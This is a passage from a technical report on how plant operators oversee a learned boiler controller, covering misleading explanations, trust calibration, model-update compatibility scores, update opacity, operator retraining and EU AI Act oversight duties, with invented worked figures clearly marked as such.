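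On the boiler, deciding first would suit a few large, slow decisions, such as how much heat to hold in reserve before the three o'clock start-up, but not the response to a falling drum level.

### A wrong reason for a right action

Incorrect explanations can do harm even when the advice is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some worked without help, some received only advice, and others received advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations of correct advice made people perform worse while they had the AI's help. When they later classified buildings alone, they still did worse and reasoned less well about the styles. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect.

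Cabitza (2024) reports that misleading explanations influenced participants so much that they did not verify the advice, which was correct.

Suppose steam demand on the boiler jumps and the controller correctly adds water because steam flow has risen. The pressure has also fallen, and the display shows low pressure as the main reason because its attribution method gives credit to inputs correlated with the real cause. Nobody complains about the display, since the action is correct. Over several months, a new operator learns from it to add water when the pressure drops. One night, the controller is off and the burner loses part of its fuel supply. The pressure falls, but the steam flow hasn't changed. The operator adds cold water, which lowers the pressure further.

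A plant that checks only whether operators accept the right actions would miss this problem. It could ask operators to explain what they would do by hand, or have them run the simulator without the controller. The danger is greatest where people learn the process mainly from the controller's screen. Experienced operators can check a bad explanation against what they already know, whereas many of the volunteers were probably new to architectural styles.

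### Telling people when a system fails

Designers can also tell people in advance where a system is unreliable. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI system for detecting skin cancer. For each of 15 images, participants saw the system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the system. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's prediction. Other groups saw good examples, bad examples, both or none.

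The warning had only a small and inconsistent effect. People who received it rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but whether their ratings were better calibrated depended on the measure of accuracy used. Good and bad examples had no distinguishable effects. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 images, though participants had little to learn from because they were never told which predictions were right.

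Ventura and colleagues found that the set of images people saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did (about 31% against 3% for ratings of trust). They take this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality. But their calibration score is the distance between a person's trust and the system's accuracy on that set. Someone who rated every prediction at 70% would look well calibrated on a set where the system was about 70% accurate, and badly calibrated on a set where its accuracy was much higher or lower, without having noticed any difference.

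More specific descriptions have worked better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how well an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, such descriptions could improve accuracy. They helped people identify the system's failures and made them rely on it more where it was more accurate. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the skin cancer study, but the results may differ because a description of a group shows people which cases to doubt, while a warning that small distortions can matter applies to every image. For the boiler, the equivalent would be a note that 30% of the controller's actions are inappropriate when a large steam user starts up.

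### Four displays for the boiler

The faulty transmitter is a useful test for a display because the controller receives the same readings as when demand really jumps (steam flow of 550 kg a minute, level 20 mm high) and takes the same action. These figures are also invented.

| Display | Demand has jumped | Transmitter is faulty | Difference visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart | Steam flow +10.5, level −2.5 | Steam flow +10.5, level −2.5 | Never |
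| Confidence figure | 96% | 96% | Never |
| Forecast for two minutes ahead | Predicted +2 mm, measured about +2 mm | Predicted +2 mm, measured +32 mm | After two minutes |
| Condition: "wrong if pressure is still above 39.8 bar" | Pressure 39.5 bar | Pressure 40.0 bar | Immediately |

On its own, the attribution chart can only persuade here.

The confidence figure must be defined before anyone can use it. It might be π(a | s), the probability the policy gives to the chosen action, but that measures how strongly the policy prefers the action, not how likely the action is to be appropriate. Or it might measure how closely the inputs resemble the training data, like the reliability score in the skin cancer study. That could help after a change of fuel, for instance. But a steam flow of 550 and a level 20 mm high are an ordinary combination, so these inputs would resemble the training data even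 if one of the readings were false. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included alerts on which their system was confident and wrong, and a false sensor reading can cause the same kind of error in a plant.

Comparing the forecast with measurements can reveal faults that nobody thought of, because anything that pushes the plant off the predicted path widens the gap between the two. But the operator has to wait for the measurements, and a fast process may not allow that delay. The screen also needs a sensible threshold for flagging a gap, since measurements never match a prediction exactly.

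A condition is quicker to check, but someone has to write it. Engineers could simulate a fault in each sensor and look for a second measurement that reveals it, though this would cover only the faults they simulated. The check is also one-sided. A fall in pressure doesn't prove that steam demand has risen, because a fuel problem could have caused it, just as an illegal path in a maze explanation doesn't prove that no legal path exists.

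If a condition depends only on measurements, software can test it and alert the operator when it fails. A written condition is more useful when it depends on something the software has no data on. For example, an operator can check "Wrong if the large steam user has not started" with one radio call, and may already know the answer from the handover.

This ranking is based on how the displays work on one kind of fault. None of the experiments above tested a process forecast, and a smooth predicted curve might persuade people just as a bar chart does. A fair comparison would be to show operators both versions of the case and count how often they accept each.

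### From volunteers to operators

Trained operators may check more than online volunteers do, because they know the process and a mistake can damage the plant or injure a colleague. In the maze experiments, higher pay reduced overreliance, which suggests that such stakes matter. It is less certain that expertise protects operators. Recruiting experience didn't prevent the persuasive effect of charts in the job applicant study. In the student dropout study, wrong advice misled people with AI experience less often than people without it (32% of cases against 40%), but they also followed right advice slightly less often (47% against 51%), so they may simply have been more skeptical. Both kinds of experience differ from years of running a boiler, so these results may not hold for plant operators.

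Other differences could make operators more vulnerable. The AI systems were wrong in 27% to 50% of cases in the studies of cars, applicants, drone alerts and students, compared with 2% of actions in the boiler example. When errors are that rare, checking seldom finds one, and operators may stop checking.

A study volunteer also makes a decision that stands until the next case. When a learned controller acts directly, its action takes effect whether or not anyone has read the explanation, and another follows a minute later. An operator who doesn't read the explanation can't be persuaded by it, so failing to notice a bad action may be a bigger problem than accepting a bad reason for it. The results on switching apply more closely to advisory systems such as COMPAS, where the operator makes the final decision.

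Operators have an advantage over participants in several of these experiments because they see what happens next. If a convincing chart accompanies a bad feedwater setting, operators will usually see the mistake in the drum level within minutes. A setting that wastes a little gas is harder to notice, so a persuasive explanation for it could go unchallenged for months.

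## What a model change does to the operator's judgement

An operator who works with the same controller for months learns when it goes wrong. On the boiler, the operator might learn to check the controller whenever a large steam user starts up. But that rule is based on one version of the controller. If engineers retrain the controller, the rule may no longer hold, even though the screen looks the same.

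### Learning where a controller errs

People can learn such rules from experience. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants used an AI translator and could ask it to translate again when they suspected an error. With practice, they answered more questions correctly and their scores moved closer to the best possible score, which required requesting a new translation when necessary.

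This learning may happen in jumps. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with help from AI. After each decision, participants found out whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases. When it did change, it moved on average about as far as a standard statistical calculation would give. Estimates were more likely to change when the feedback contradicted them more strongly.

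Biswas and colleagues warn that a person's estimate may shift slightly even when the person reports no change. But if operators learn in a similar way, their expectations will stay fixed through long stretches of ordinary operation and change after a surprise. After an update, an operator might therefore not start relearning until the new controller makes an obvious mistake.

### The compatibility score

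Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a way to measure how much of a user's knowledge remains valid after an update. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old model handled correctly that the new model also handles correctly:

C = Σ A_old(x) · A_new(x) / Σ A_old(x)

A_old(x) is 1 if the old model's action in case x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and A_new(x) is defined the same way for the new model.

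Suppose engineers compare two versions of the boiler's controller in 1,000 situations. The old version is right in 950 of them and the new one in 980, but 15 of the new version's 20 errors occur in situations where the old one was right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 935 | 15 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

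The score is 935/950, or about 0.98.

Suppose that all 50 of the old version's errors came during start-ups of the large steam user, and that the operator has learned to check only those 50 situations and catches every error in them. The updated controller makes 20 errors, but 15 of them occur in other situations, such as when steam demand suddenly drops. The operator still checks the same situations, so catches 5 errors and misses 15, whereas none got through before the update.

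The harm depends on how good the operator's checks were. If the operator catches a share h of the errors in the situations they check, 50(1 − h) errors get through before the update and 15 + 5(1 − h) after it. The two numbers are equal when h is two thirds. Operators who catch less than that let fewer errors through from the first day of the new version, and one who never checks anything lets through 20 instead of 50. Operators who catch more than two thirds let more errors through after the update, and the increase is largest for those who knew the old controller best.

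A score of 0.98 is close to the worst possible in this example, because even if all 20 errors were new, the score would be 930/950, which also rounds to 0.98. When both versions are very accurate, counting the new errors is more informative. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses a related measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of all cases that change from right to wrong. Here it is 15/1,000, or 1.5%. Those 15 cases are three quarters of the new version's errors, and they occur where the operator has learned not to look.

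The score doesn't reflect any particular operator's habits. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it adds no errors in the cases where that user trusts the model. If a second boiler operator has always checked the controller during sudden drops in demand as well, all 15 new errors occur in cases this operator already checks. The update is then harmless for the second operator, although the score is the same for both. Engineers who can't track what each of four crews has learned would have to aim for global compatibility, which means no new errors anywhere.

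Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee a high compatibility score. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 200 examples and again on 5,000, to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would default and whether hospital patients would die. The larger training sets improved the predictions in all six combinations of model and task, but the scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one got right. A plant that adds one winter's records to several years of data makes a much smaller change, so its score might be much higher.

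### A more accurate adviser and a worse result

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how updates affect people. Paid volunteers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or they could have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so someone who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, participants had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

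After 75 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in one of three ways. For some participants, Marvin kept making errors on the same kind of object. For others, it made errors on only a subset of those objects, such as small blue squares. The remaining participants got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly.

Compatible updates improved people's results. With the incompatible update, people did worse than they would have with no update, even though the model, Marvin, had become more accurate. Their results dropped after the change, then stabilized as they learned the new pattern.

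The payments help explain why a small improvement could do so much damage. Someone who had learned the original pattern perfectly earned an average of 3.2 cents a round, and learning the new pattern perfectly would raise this to 3.4. But if all of Marvin's new errors fell on objects where this person had learned to trust it, they would earn only 0.2 cents a round until they noticed. With 75 rounds left, anyone who took more than about five rounds to relearn the pattern would earn less than if Marvin had never changed.

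The incompatible update also made the pattern harder to learn, because the pattern now depended on three features of an object instead of two. The extra feature alone probably doesn't explain the loss, since the compatible update added one too. But people could safely keep using their old rule after the compatible update, and lost only the chance to accept a few more correct answers.

Relearning could be slower in a plant than in this game. The game showed the result of every decision immediately, whereas a boiler operator may never find out that a firing rate was slightly wrong. New errors may also be so rare that an operator goes months without seeing one. On the other hand, operators understand their process, while Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself.

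### Noticing that the model has changed

An operator who noticed the change could start checking more widely before anything went wrong. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced model change. It asked 252 online participants to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, a face recognition model produced a list of possible matches. The software chose at random between a 2017 model and a more accurate 2021 model. After every trial but the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous trial.

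Participants were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57.0% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 61.6% of those where it hadn't. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about −0.1, so participants had essentially no ability to tell the two situations apart.

This is striking because the models behaved very differently. The old one returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one only 20, and the screen showed the number for both trials. But the photograph usually changed between trials too, so participants couldn't easily tell whether a different list came from a different model or a different face. A boiler operator has a similar problem, because an unusual firing rate could come from a new policy, colder feedwater or a different pattern of demand. The operator does have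 the advantage of years spent watching the same boiler, rather than eight trials.

Participants rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which model was which, giving it 33.6 on average against 18.3 for the old one on a scale from −100 to 100. They also found somewhat more of the correct matches with the new model (63% against 56%), although they made false matches about as often. But participants who believed that the model had changed scrolled through only about two more results and spent no more time on the task. If operators react in the same way, even a correct suspicion that the controller has changed may not lead them to check it more.

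In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo identification website that a new model was available and let them switch between it and the old one for two weeks. Seven generally preferred the new model. The users knew the model was new but had conflicting theories about how it differed. Some believed it was better at matching eyes and ears, while another believed the old model considered a wider range of features. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

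### New explanations for the same advice

A model change can also alter the explanations that operators see, even when the recommended action stays the same. After retraining, for example, the boiler's attribution chart might assign most of a change in firing rate to pressure instead of steam flow.

Wang and Yin isolated this effect in *Watch Out for Updates* (2023). Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. For each case, they saw an AI model's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it. After 15 cases, the researchers said they were updating the model. In the next 15, all groups working on the same task saw the same predictions, but the explanations resembled the old model's closely, partly or hardly at all, depending on the group. Participants were never told which predictions were correct.

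People noticed when the explanations changed, especially if they had understood the old ones. In the loan task, where people had some idea of what should matter, their stated trust rose when the new explanations fitted common sense better and fell when they fitted it worse. In the mushroom task, where most people had no such expectations, stated trust did not change reliably. The new explanations did not reliably affect how often people followed the advice in either task.

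Only the explanations differed between the groups, so people weren't wrong to keep accepting the advice. The experiment can't show whether they would have rejected the advice if it had become worse, but it does suggest that plants shouldn't count on a changed chart to make operators more careful. Wang and Yin deliberately made the changes obvious, and they expect the subtler changes in real updates to have no more effect on acceptance.

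Among participants who had understood the old explanations, those who perceived a bigger change tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to improve a model and so take a large change as a sign of a large improvement. An operator who reasons this way could become less careful just when their knowledge of the controller is most out of date.

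### Update opacity

Even an operator who knows that the controller has changed may not know why it now acts differently. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this problem update opacity in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). Hatherley says it occurs when experts can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from a previous version for the same input.

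Suppose that at 40.3 bar and steady demand, the old boiler controller would have cut the firing rate from 70% to 66%, and the new one cuts it to 62%. The managers may have raised the price of gas in the reward, in which case the larger cut is intentional, but the operator should expect a smaller reserve of heat at three o'clock. Or the new training data may have included readings from a faulty pressure sensor, in which case the operator should call the engineers. The operator needs to know the reason for the difference to choose the right response, and can't work it out from the firing rate alone.

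Hatherley argues that ordinary explanations can't solve this problem because they describe only the current version. A chart showing that high pressure lowered the firing rate could have looked much the same before the update. This is true of a single chart, but the conclusion is too strong if the plant has kept the old policy. Shapley values for two policies can be subtracted from each other, provided that both use the same background data. For the earlier jump in steam demand, the result might be:

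| | Old policy | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam flow | +10.5 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Drum level | −2.5 | −5.5 | −3 |
| Change in feedwater | +8% | +5% | −3 |

The whole difference comes from a stronger response to the high level reading. An operator who knows that swelling makes this reading misleading would have good reason to be suspicious. The subtraction doesn't explain why retraining strengthened the response, and it has the other weaknesses of attribution.

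With a readable policy, operators would see the change in the rule itself. In the earlier feedwater equation, the factor for the level might go from 0.5 to 0.8, which would reduce the increase from 40 to 34 kg a minute. Hatherley suggests that plainly interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until there are better remedies for update opacity.

Information about an update can also exist without helping the operator. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes three ways this kind of understanding can fail. The developers may not have recorded what changed, the user may not be able to get the record when it is needed, or the user may be unable to apply it. On the boiler, the engineers might have deleted the old policy, or written a report that the night shift can't open. They might also have reported only that the average reward rose by 4%, from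 which an operator can't learn anything about a falling drum level.

In response to the objection that people also change their minds without being called opaque, Hatherley argues that a human expert can answer questions about the change, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one person. Both points apply in a control room. The incoming operator can ask the outgoing one about a new habit during the handover, and a retrained controller changes its behavior for all four crews at once.

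Hatherley also expects update opacity to slow relearning after an update. The argument is plausible, but Hatherley did not measure the effect. In the game with Marvin, participants relearned from results alone, and no group received an explanation of the change.

### The closest evidence on controllers

None of the studies found for this report tested plant operators before and after an update to a learned controller. The model at ENEOS Materials stayed the same. The program in the Nanjing accident had not changed either, and its error came from a false reading.

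*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the closest experiment. In it, 280 online participants watched a reinforcement learning policy play a simple computer game, moving around a board to collect colored balls and avoid lava. Participants corrected moves they disagreed with, and the software then proposed whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched their corrections. Most participants could adopt the new policy or keep the old one.

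The updates often helped, but less reliably than they seemed to. In a group that received every update automatically, the new policy did better in 74% of comparisons on the board where people had given their corrections, but in only 65% when the researchers averaged its results over 18 boards. Another group watched the old and new policies play on the board where they had just given corrections, then chose between them. When the update had made the policy worse overall, this group made the right choice only 42% of the time, although the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. Participants did better when they saw the policies on a board chosen to bring out the differences between them.

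These participants weren't experts, and they could compare two complete runs without danger or time pressure. Still, a boiler operator could make the same mistake by watching a new controller through a quiet week and concluding that it would also handle a start-up well.

### Extending the score to control actions

Bansal and colleagues apply their score to models that choose between two answers for each separate case. A controller chooses each action from a continuous range, and that action affects the situations that follow. The version below is this report's extension of their score, and nobody has tested it on a plant.

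A continuous action needs a range of acceptable values, because two good controllers will rarely choose exactly the same firing rate. Engineers would have to set this range for each situation, probably with a simulator. Suppose they do so for four situations:

| Situation | Appropriate firing rate | Old policy | New policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 58–66% | 62% | 65% | Both right |
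| Slightly falling demand | 58–66% | 65% | 67% | New error |
| Start-up | 70–80% | 66% | 72% | Old policy wrong, so not counted |
| Sudden drop in demand | 40–50% | 45% | 60% | New error |

The old policy was right in three situations and the new one is also right in one of those three, so the score is 1/3. If the engineers widen every range by one percentage point at each end, 67% becomes acceptable and the score doubles to 2/3. Engineers should therefore calculate the score for several tolerances. They should also report the size of each new error, since missing the range by 1 point is much less serious than missing it by 10.

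Even with a perfect score, the operator could still notice a difference. During steady demand, both policies are right, but the new one fires at 65% instead of 62%. An operator who expects 62% may override it for no good reason. *MUSCLE* (2024) argues that when an update to a language model can't improve an answer, it should at least stay consistent with what users expect. For a controller, engineers could report separately how often the action changes enough for an operator to notice.

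Choosing which situations to test is harder. In the game with Marvin, accepting an answer did not affect the next object. On a boiler, the firing rate helps determine the pressure a minute later, so a new policy can move the plant into states that rarely appear in the old records. Solomon and colleagues account for this by defining a policy's value as an average over the states and actions that the policy itself produces.

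Suppose a higher gas price leads the new policy to run the boiler at a lower pressure. Among the situations that the old policy handles correctly, the new one gets 20% of the low-pressure ones wrong and 1% of the others.

| | Old records | States the new policy produces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these situations at low pressure | 2% | 60% |
| New errors at low pressure | 0.4% | 12% |
| New errors at other pressures | 0.98% | 0.4% |
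| Compatibility score | 0.986 | 0.876 |

The policies are the same in both columns, but the share of new errors is about nine times as high in the second. Engineers wouldn't see this difference by comparing the two policies' proposed actions on a running plant, because the old policy would still determine which states occur. They would have to run the new policy in a simulator, or on the plant under close supervision.

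Low pressure also creates a different problem for the operator. If the old controller almost never let the pressure fall that far, the operator has learned no rule about what happens there, rather than a false one. It would therefore help to report new errors in familiar states separately from errors in unfamiliar ones, since an operator may be overconfident in the first case and inexperienced in the second.

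Engineers would need to count events as well as minutes. A controller that acts once a minute would get the same score for 15 new errors within 15 minutes as for one new error on each of 15 days, but the operator would have one chance to learn in the first case and 15 in the second. A sequence of actions can also be wrong even if each action is within its range. For example, a series of small cuts can use up the boiler's reserve of heat before a start-up. To catch this, engineers would have to judge whole start-ups and upsets as well as single actions.

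If the boiler itself has changed, the old controller is no longer a good standard. With a new burner, for example, the firing rate that used to be right at a given pressure may be too high. The score should then use ranges that suit the new burner, so that the old policy's outdated actions are not counted. A new policy could score 1 on this basis and still surprise an operator who is used to the old burner.

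## How to prepare operators for a changed controller

Suppose the boiler's engineers have another winter of records and want to retrain the controller. Preparing the operators begins with how the engineers retrain it, because that affects how many of the operators' habits will still work afterward.

### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training ignores the previous version of a model, as Bansal and colleagues point out, so it has no preference for keeping what the old version got right. They propose adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

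L_c = L + λ·D

L is the usual penalty for errors. D, called dissonance, is an extra penalty for errors in cases that the old model handled correctly, and λ (lambda) is the weight on D. If L and D measure errors in the same way, setting λ = 2 makes the penalty for one new error equal to that for three old errors left uncorrected. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes λ as the setting that adjusts the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy.

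The earlier boiler example shows what this trade-off means for operators. The old controller was wrong in 50 of 1,000 situations, all of them start-ups. Suppose the operators check only start-ups and catch 80% of the errors there, so they miss 10. The table compares three possible new versions, with invented figures.

| | No penalty | Moderate λ | Large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New errors | 15 | 4 | 1 |
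| Old errors that remain | 5 | 21 | 39 |
| All errors | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Errors that get through at first | 16 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Errors that get through once operators check the right situations | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Without the penalty, the new version makes the fewest errors, but more of them get through at first than before the update. With a moderate λ, that number never rises above the original 10. Compared with no penalty, a moderate λ lets through almost eight fewer errors per 1,000 situations while operators are relearning, and one more afterwards. The penalty is therefore worthwhile unless the new version stays in use after the relearning for at least about eight times as long as the relearning took.

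Engineers would have to adapt the formula to a controller. L could be the negative of the expected total reward, and D could measure how far the new action falls outside the acceptable range wherever the old action was inside it. Engineers would then need those ranges before training, and would have to recalculate them if the equipment has changed.

Bansal and colleagues also describe a variant called imitation, which penalizes differences between the old and new models' predicted probabilities. A similar penalty for the boiler controller would avoid harmless surprises, such as a firing rate of 65% where operators expect 62%. But it would also make the new policy more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes during start-ups.

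### Finding where two policies disagree

Whatever λ the engineers choose, some actions will change. Operators need to know which ones, and they can't watch 1,000 situations to find out. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a method that picks out the most important differences between two reinforcement learning policies. For the boiler, it would work as follows:

1. The old policy runs the simulated boiler. At every step, the software also computes what the new policy would do.
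2. When the two actions differ, the software lets each policy continue separately for a fixed number of steps and saves both paths.
3. It returns to the point of disagreement, and the old policy carries on until the next one.
4. The software repeats all this with the new policy in charge, because the policy in charge determines which states occur.
5. It ranks the disagreements and shows the top few side by side, leaving out near-duplicates.

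The ranking compares where the two paths end:

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

s₁ and s₂ are the final states of the two paths, and V is the sum of both policies' rescaled estimates of how good a state is. A disagreement scores low if both paths end in equally good states, for example when two cars pass a truck on different sides.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 online participants, who watched pairs of policies play a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best policy averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. Participants who saw a separate set of important moments for each policy struggled to pick the better player. A few of them thought the best policy was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs. Participants who saw the policies' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. The two groups' confidence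 did not differ significantly, so confidence would have been a poor guide to whether a person had understood the difference.

In a second experiment, closer to what the boiler operators need, 45 participants had to say how simulated drivers with different rewards behaved, such as which one prioritized speed more. The disagreement clips helped significantly in only one of the two comparisons, largely because the other method's clips of one driver all happened to show it in the same lane. The evidence that disagreement clips help people choose between policies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people understand how policies differ, and none of it comes from plant operators.

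*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses much the same procedure to collect the states that each policy ends up in after the two policies disagree. On the boiler, these states might show that the new policy usually ends at a lower pressure, which an operator could remember more easily than a set of clips.

The method needs two changes before engineers can use it on a plant. The software should count a difference in firing rate as a disagreement only if it exceeds some threshold, such as 3 percentage points. Engineers should rank disagreements by plant measurements as well as by the policies' own estimates. If both policies learned from a simulator that didn't model swelling in the drum, both might misjudge the same state, and the software would then rank a dangerous disagreement near the bottom.

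### Shadow running and simulator sessions

In shadow running, the new policy computes actions from live data while the old one keeps control. Engineers can see how the new policy responds to real sensors and disturbances without risk to the plant.

However, shadow running is slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the new version mishandles 15% of sudden drops in steam demand, which happen eight times a month. A two-week trial includes about four drops, and the chance that the new version handles all four well is 0.85⁴, or 52%. Over three months and 24 drops, that chance falls to 2%. Engineers can save time by replaying old records, since two years of them would contain about 192 drops. But they still need the simulator, because neither a replay nor a shadow run can show where the new policy's actions would lead.

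CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant. Operators could help at each stage. An engineer could show them a recorded situation and the action each version of the controller would take, without saying which version is which, and ask which action they would accept. Hiding the version matters because people may assume that an update is an improvement.

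Operators also need practice at stepping in. The shadow operator experiment included deliberate controller errors in training, but it had too few participants to show how much this helped. A two-hour session for a new boiler controller might contain twelve scenarios. Some would include the new version's known errors, others a faulty sensor, and the rest correct actions that look strange to someone used to the old version. Without the correct actions, an operator could pass by overriding everything. CISA's guidance also suggests training people to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, which would help when a steam flow transmitter is faulty.

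If half of the simulated actions in training are wrong, operators may return to the plant expecting far more errors than the real 20 in 1,000 and override good actions. Instructors should therefore tell operators the real rate and end the training with a long run in which little or nothing goes wrong.

For twelve operators, the sessions take 24 working hours per update, plus the time to write the scenarios. Writing them may come to take less work. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the simulator company GSE Solutions and the AI company Nuclearn plan tools that would let instructors create scenarios by describing them in ordinary language. Nuclearn also plans a sandbox for assessing proposed plant changes before anyone makes them. The October 2026 announcement includes no results for these tools.

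### Widening the controller's authority in stages

After shadow running, the new version can advise the operator, then control the boiler within narrow limits, and finally take over fully. One way to limit it is to let each action move from the old policy's choice toward the new one's by at most δ percentage points. With δ = 3, the four situations from the earlier comparison of policies turn out like this:

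| Situation | Appropriate firing rate | Old policy | New policy | Action applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 58–66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Slightly falling demand | 58–66% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Start-up | 70–80% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Sudden drop in demand | 40–50% | 45% | 60% | 48% |

The limit prevents the serious error after a sudden drop but not the minor error. It also blocks half of the improvement at start-up, which leaves the firing rate just short of the appropriate range. The main drawback of a staged introduction is that a limit set around the old policy restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

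Engineers should widen the limits after a set number of events rather than a set number of weeks, because a quiet month provides little evidence about start-ups. If they require 20 sudden drops, a controller version that mishandles 15% of them has only a 4% chance of handling all 20 correctly. At eight drops a month, this test takes two and a half months.

Operators also need a quick way to return to the old policy. The simplest is to keep it running in the background so that one command restores it. CISA advises plants to set thresholds at which they revert to control without AI, and to make sure that conventional automation or manual operation can take over. A plant needs this second fallback when the old policy no longer suits the equipment, and may also need it when the new version has left the boiler at a pressure the old one rarely handled. The screen should show the version number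 beside the firing rate so that operators know which version is running and which of their habits apply.

The best practical example of staged authority is the six-month review period at ENEOS Materials. But the controller there was being installed for the first time, not updated, and there was no similar plant without a review period for comparison.

### A one-page change notice

The crew on duty when the new version starts may have missed or forgotten part of the preparation, so they need a page they can read at handover. The example below uses invented figures.

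| Boiler controller | Version 8 replaces version 7 on Monday at 10:00 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Engineers retrained the controller on last winter's records. Its goals, sensors and limits are the same. |
| Where its actions differ | Start-up of the large steam user: fires at about 72% (was 66%). Sudden drop in demand: sometimes stays near 60% (was 45%). Steady demand: about 65% (was 62%). |
| Habits that no longer hold | You could leave version 7 alone during sudden drops. Version 8 got 15 of 100 wrong in the simulator, so watch every one. Start-ups are better, with 5 errors instead of 50, but keep checking them. |
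| What to check | After steam flow drops by more than 100 kg a minute, firing should be at 50% or less within two minutes. Pressure should rise at first. If it doesn't, suspect the steam flow reading. |
| When to override | If the drop is real and firing is still above 50% after two minutes, or if pressure reaches 41.5 bar, set firing to 45% by hand. Don't override 65% in steady demand or 72% at start-up just because it is new. |
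| Not tested | Sudden drops while the spare feedwater pump is out of service. |
| Way back | Select "Version 7" on the boiler screen, then call the control engineer. |

Engineers who know about the 15 errors should first try to remove them, by retraining again or by adding a fixed limit. The notice is for the errors they can't remove before the new version is installed.

A shorter notice, by comparison, might read, "Version 8 is running. Correct actions in tests rose from 95% to 98%, and average reward rose by 4%." All of this may be true, but operators could reasonably conclude that they can check less. The notice gives them no reason to watch sudden drops, where they have learned that checking is unnecessary.

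Microsoft's *Guideline 18* supports the longer version. It advises designers to tell users about major model updates so they can adjust their expectations, and warns that a model can get worse in some areas while improving overall. The experiments on skin cancer images and on descriptions of AI behavior also support the longer version, because specific information about an AI's weaknesses seemed to help people more than a general warning. Those participants were not running a plant, so engineers should test a notice before they rely on it. They could give one crew the long version and another the short one, then run both crews through the same simulated drop in demand.

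### What the rules require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't mention retraining, but operators who know only the old version's limitations don't adequately understand an updated controller.

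*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A boiler operator may accept a bad action because six alarms are sounding, and knowing about automation bias won't change that.

The boiler's controller may also fall outside these duties, which apply only to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimization are not safety components. But a system counts as one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A controller that saves gas therefore seems to be excluded, but not if it could empty the drum.

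Whether the controller counts as high-risk may depend on the independent safety system. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists a gas pipeline maintenance tool as not high-risk where separate safety systems keep working. But that tool only predicts when maintenance is due, while the boiler's controller acts on the plant every minute. The critical infrastructure category is also limited to the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, road traffic, and digital infrastructure, and only at organizations officially designated as critical. A chemical works' own boiler would probably not qualify, though the Act has a separate route to high-risk status for safety components of regulated products.

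According to the law firm Cooley, the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Most of these duties will not apply directly to AI in machinery, which the EU regulates separately. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an older controller could come under the Act if retraining counts as such a change.

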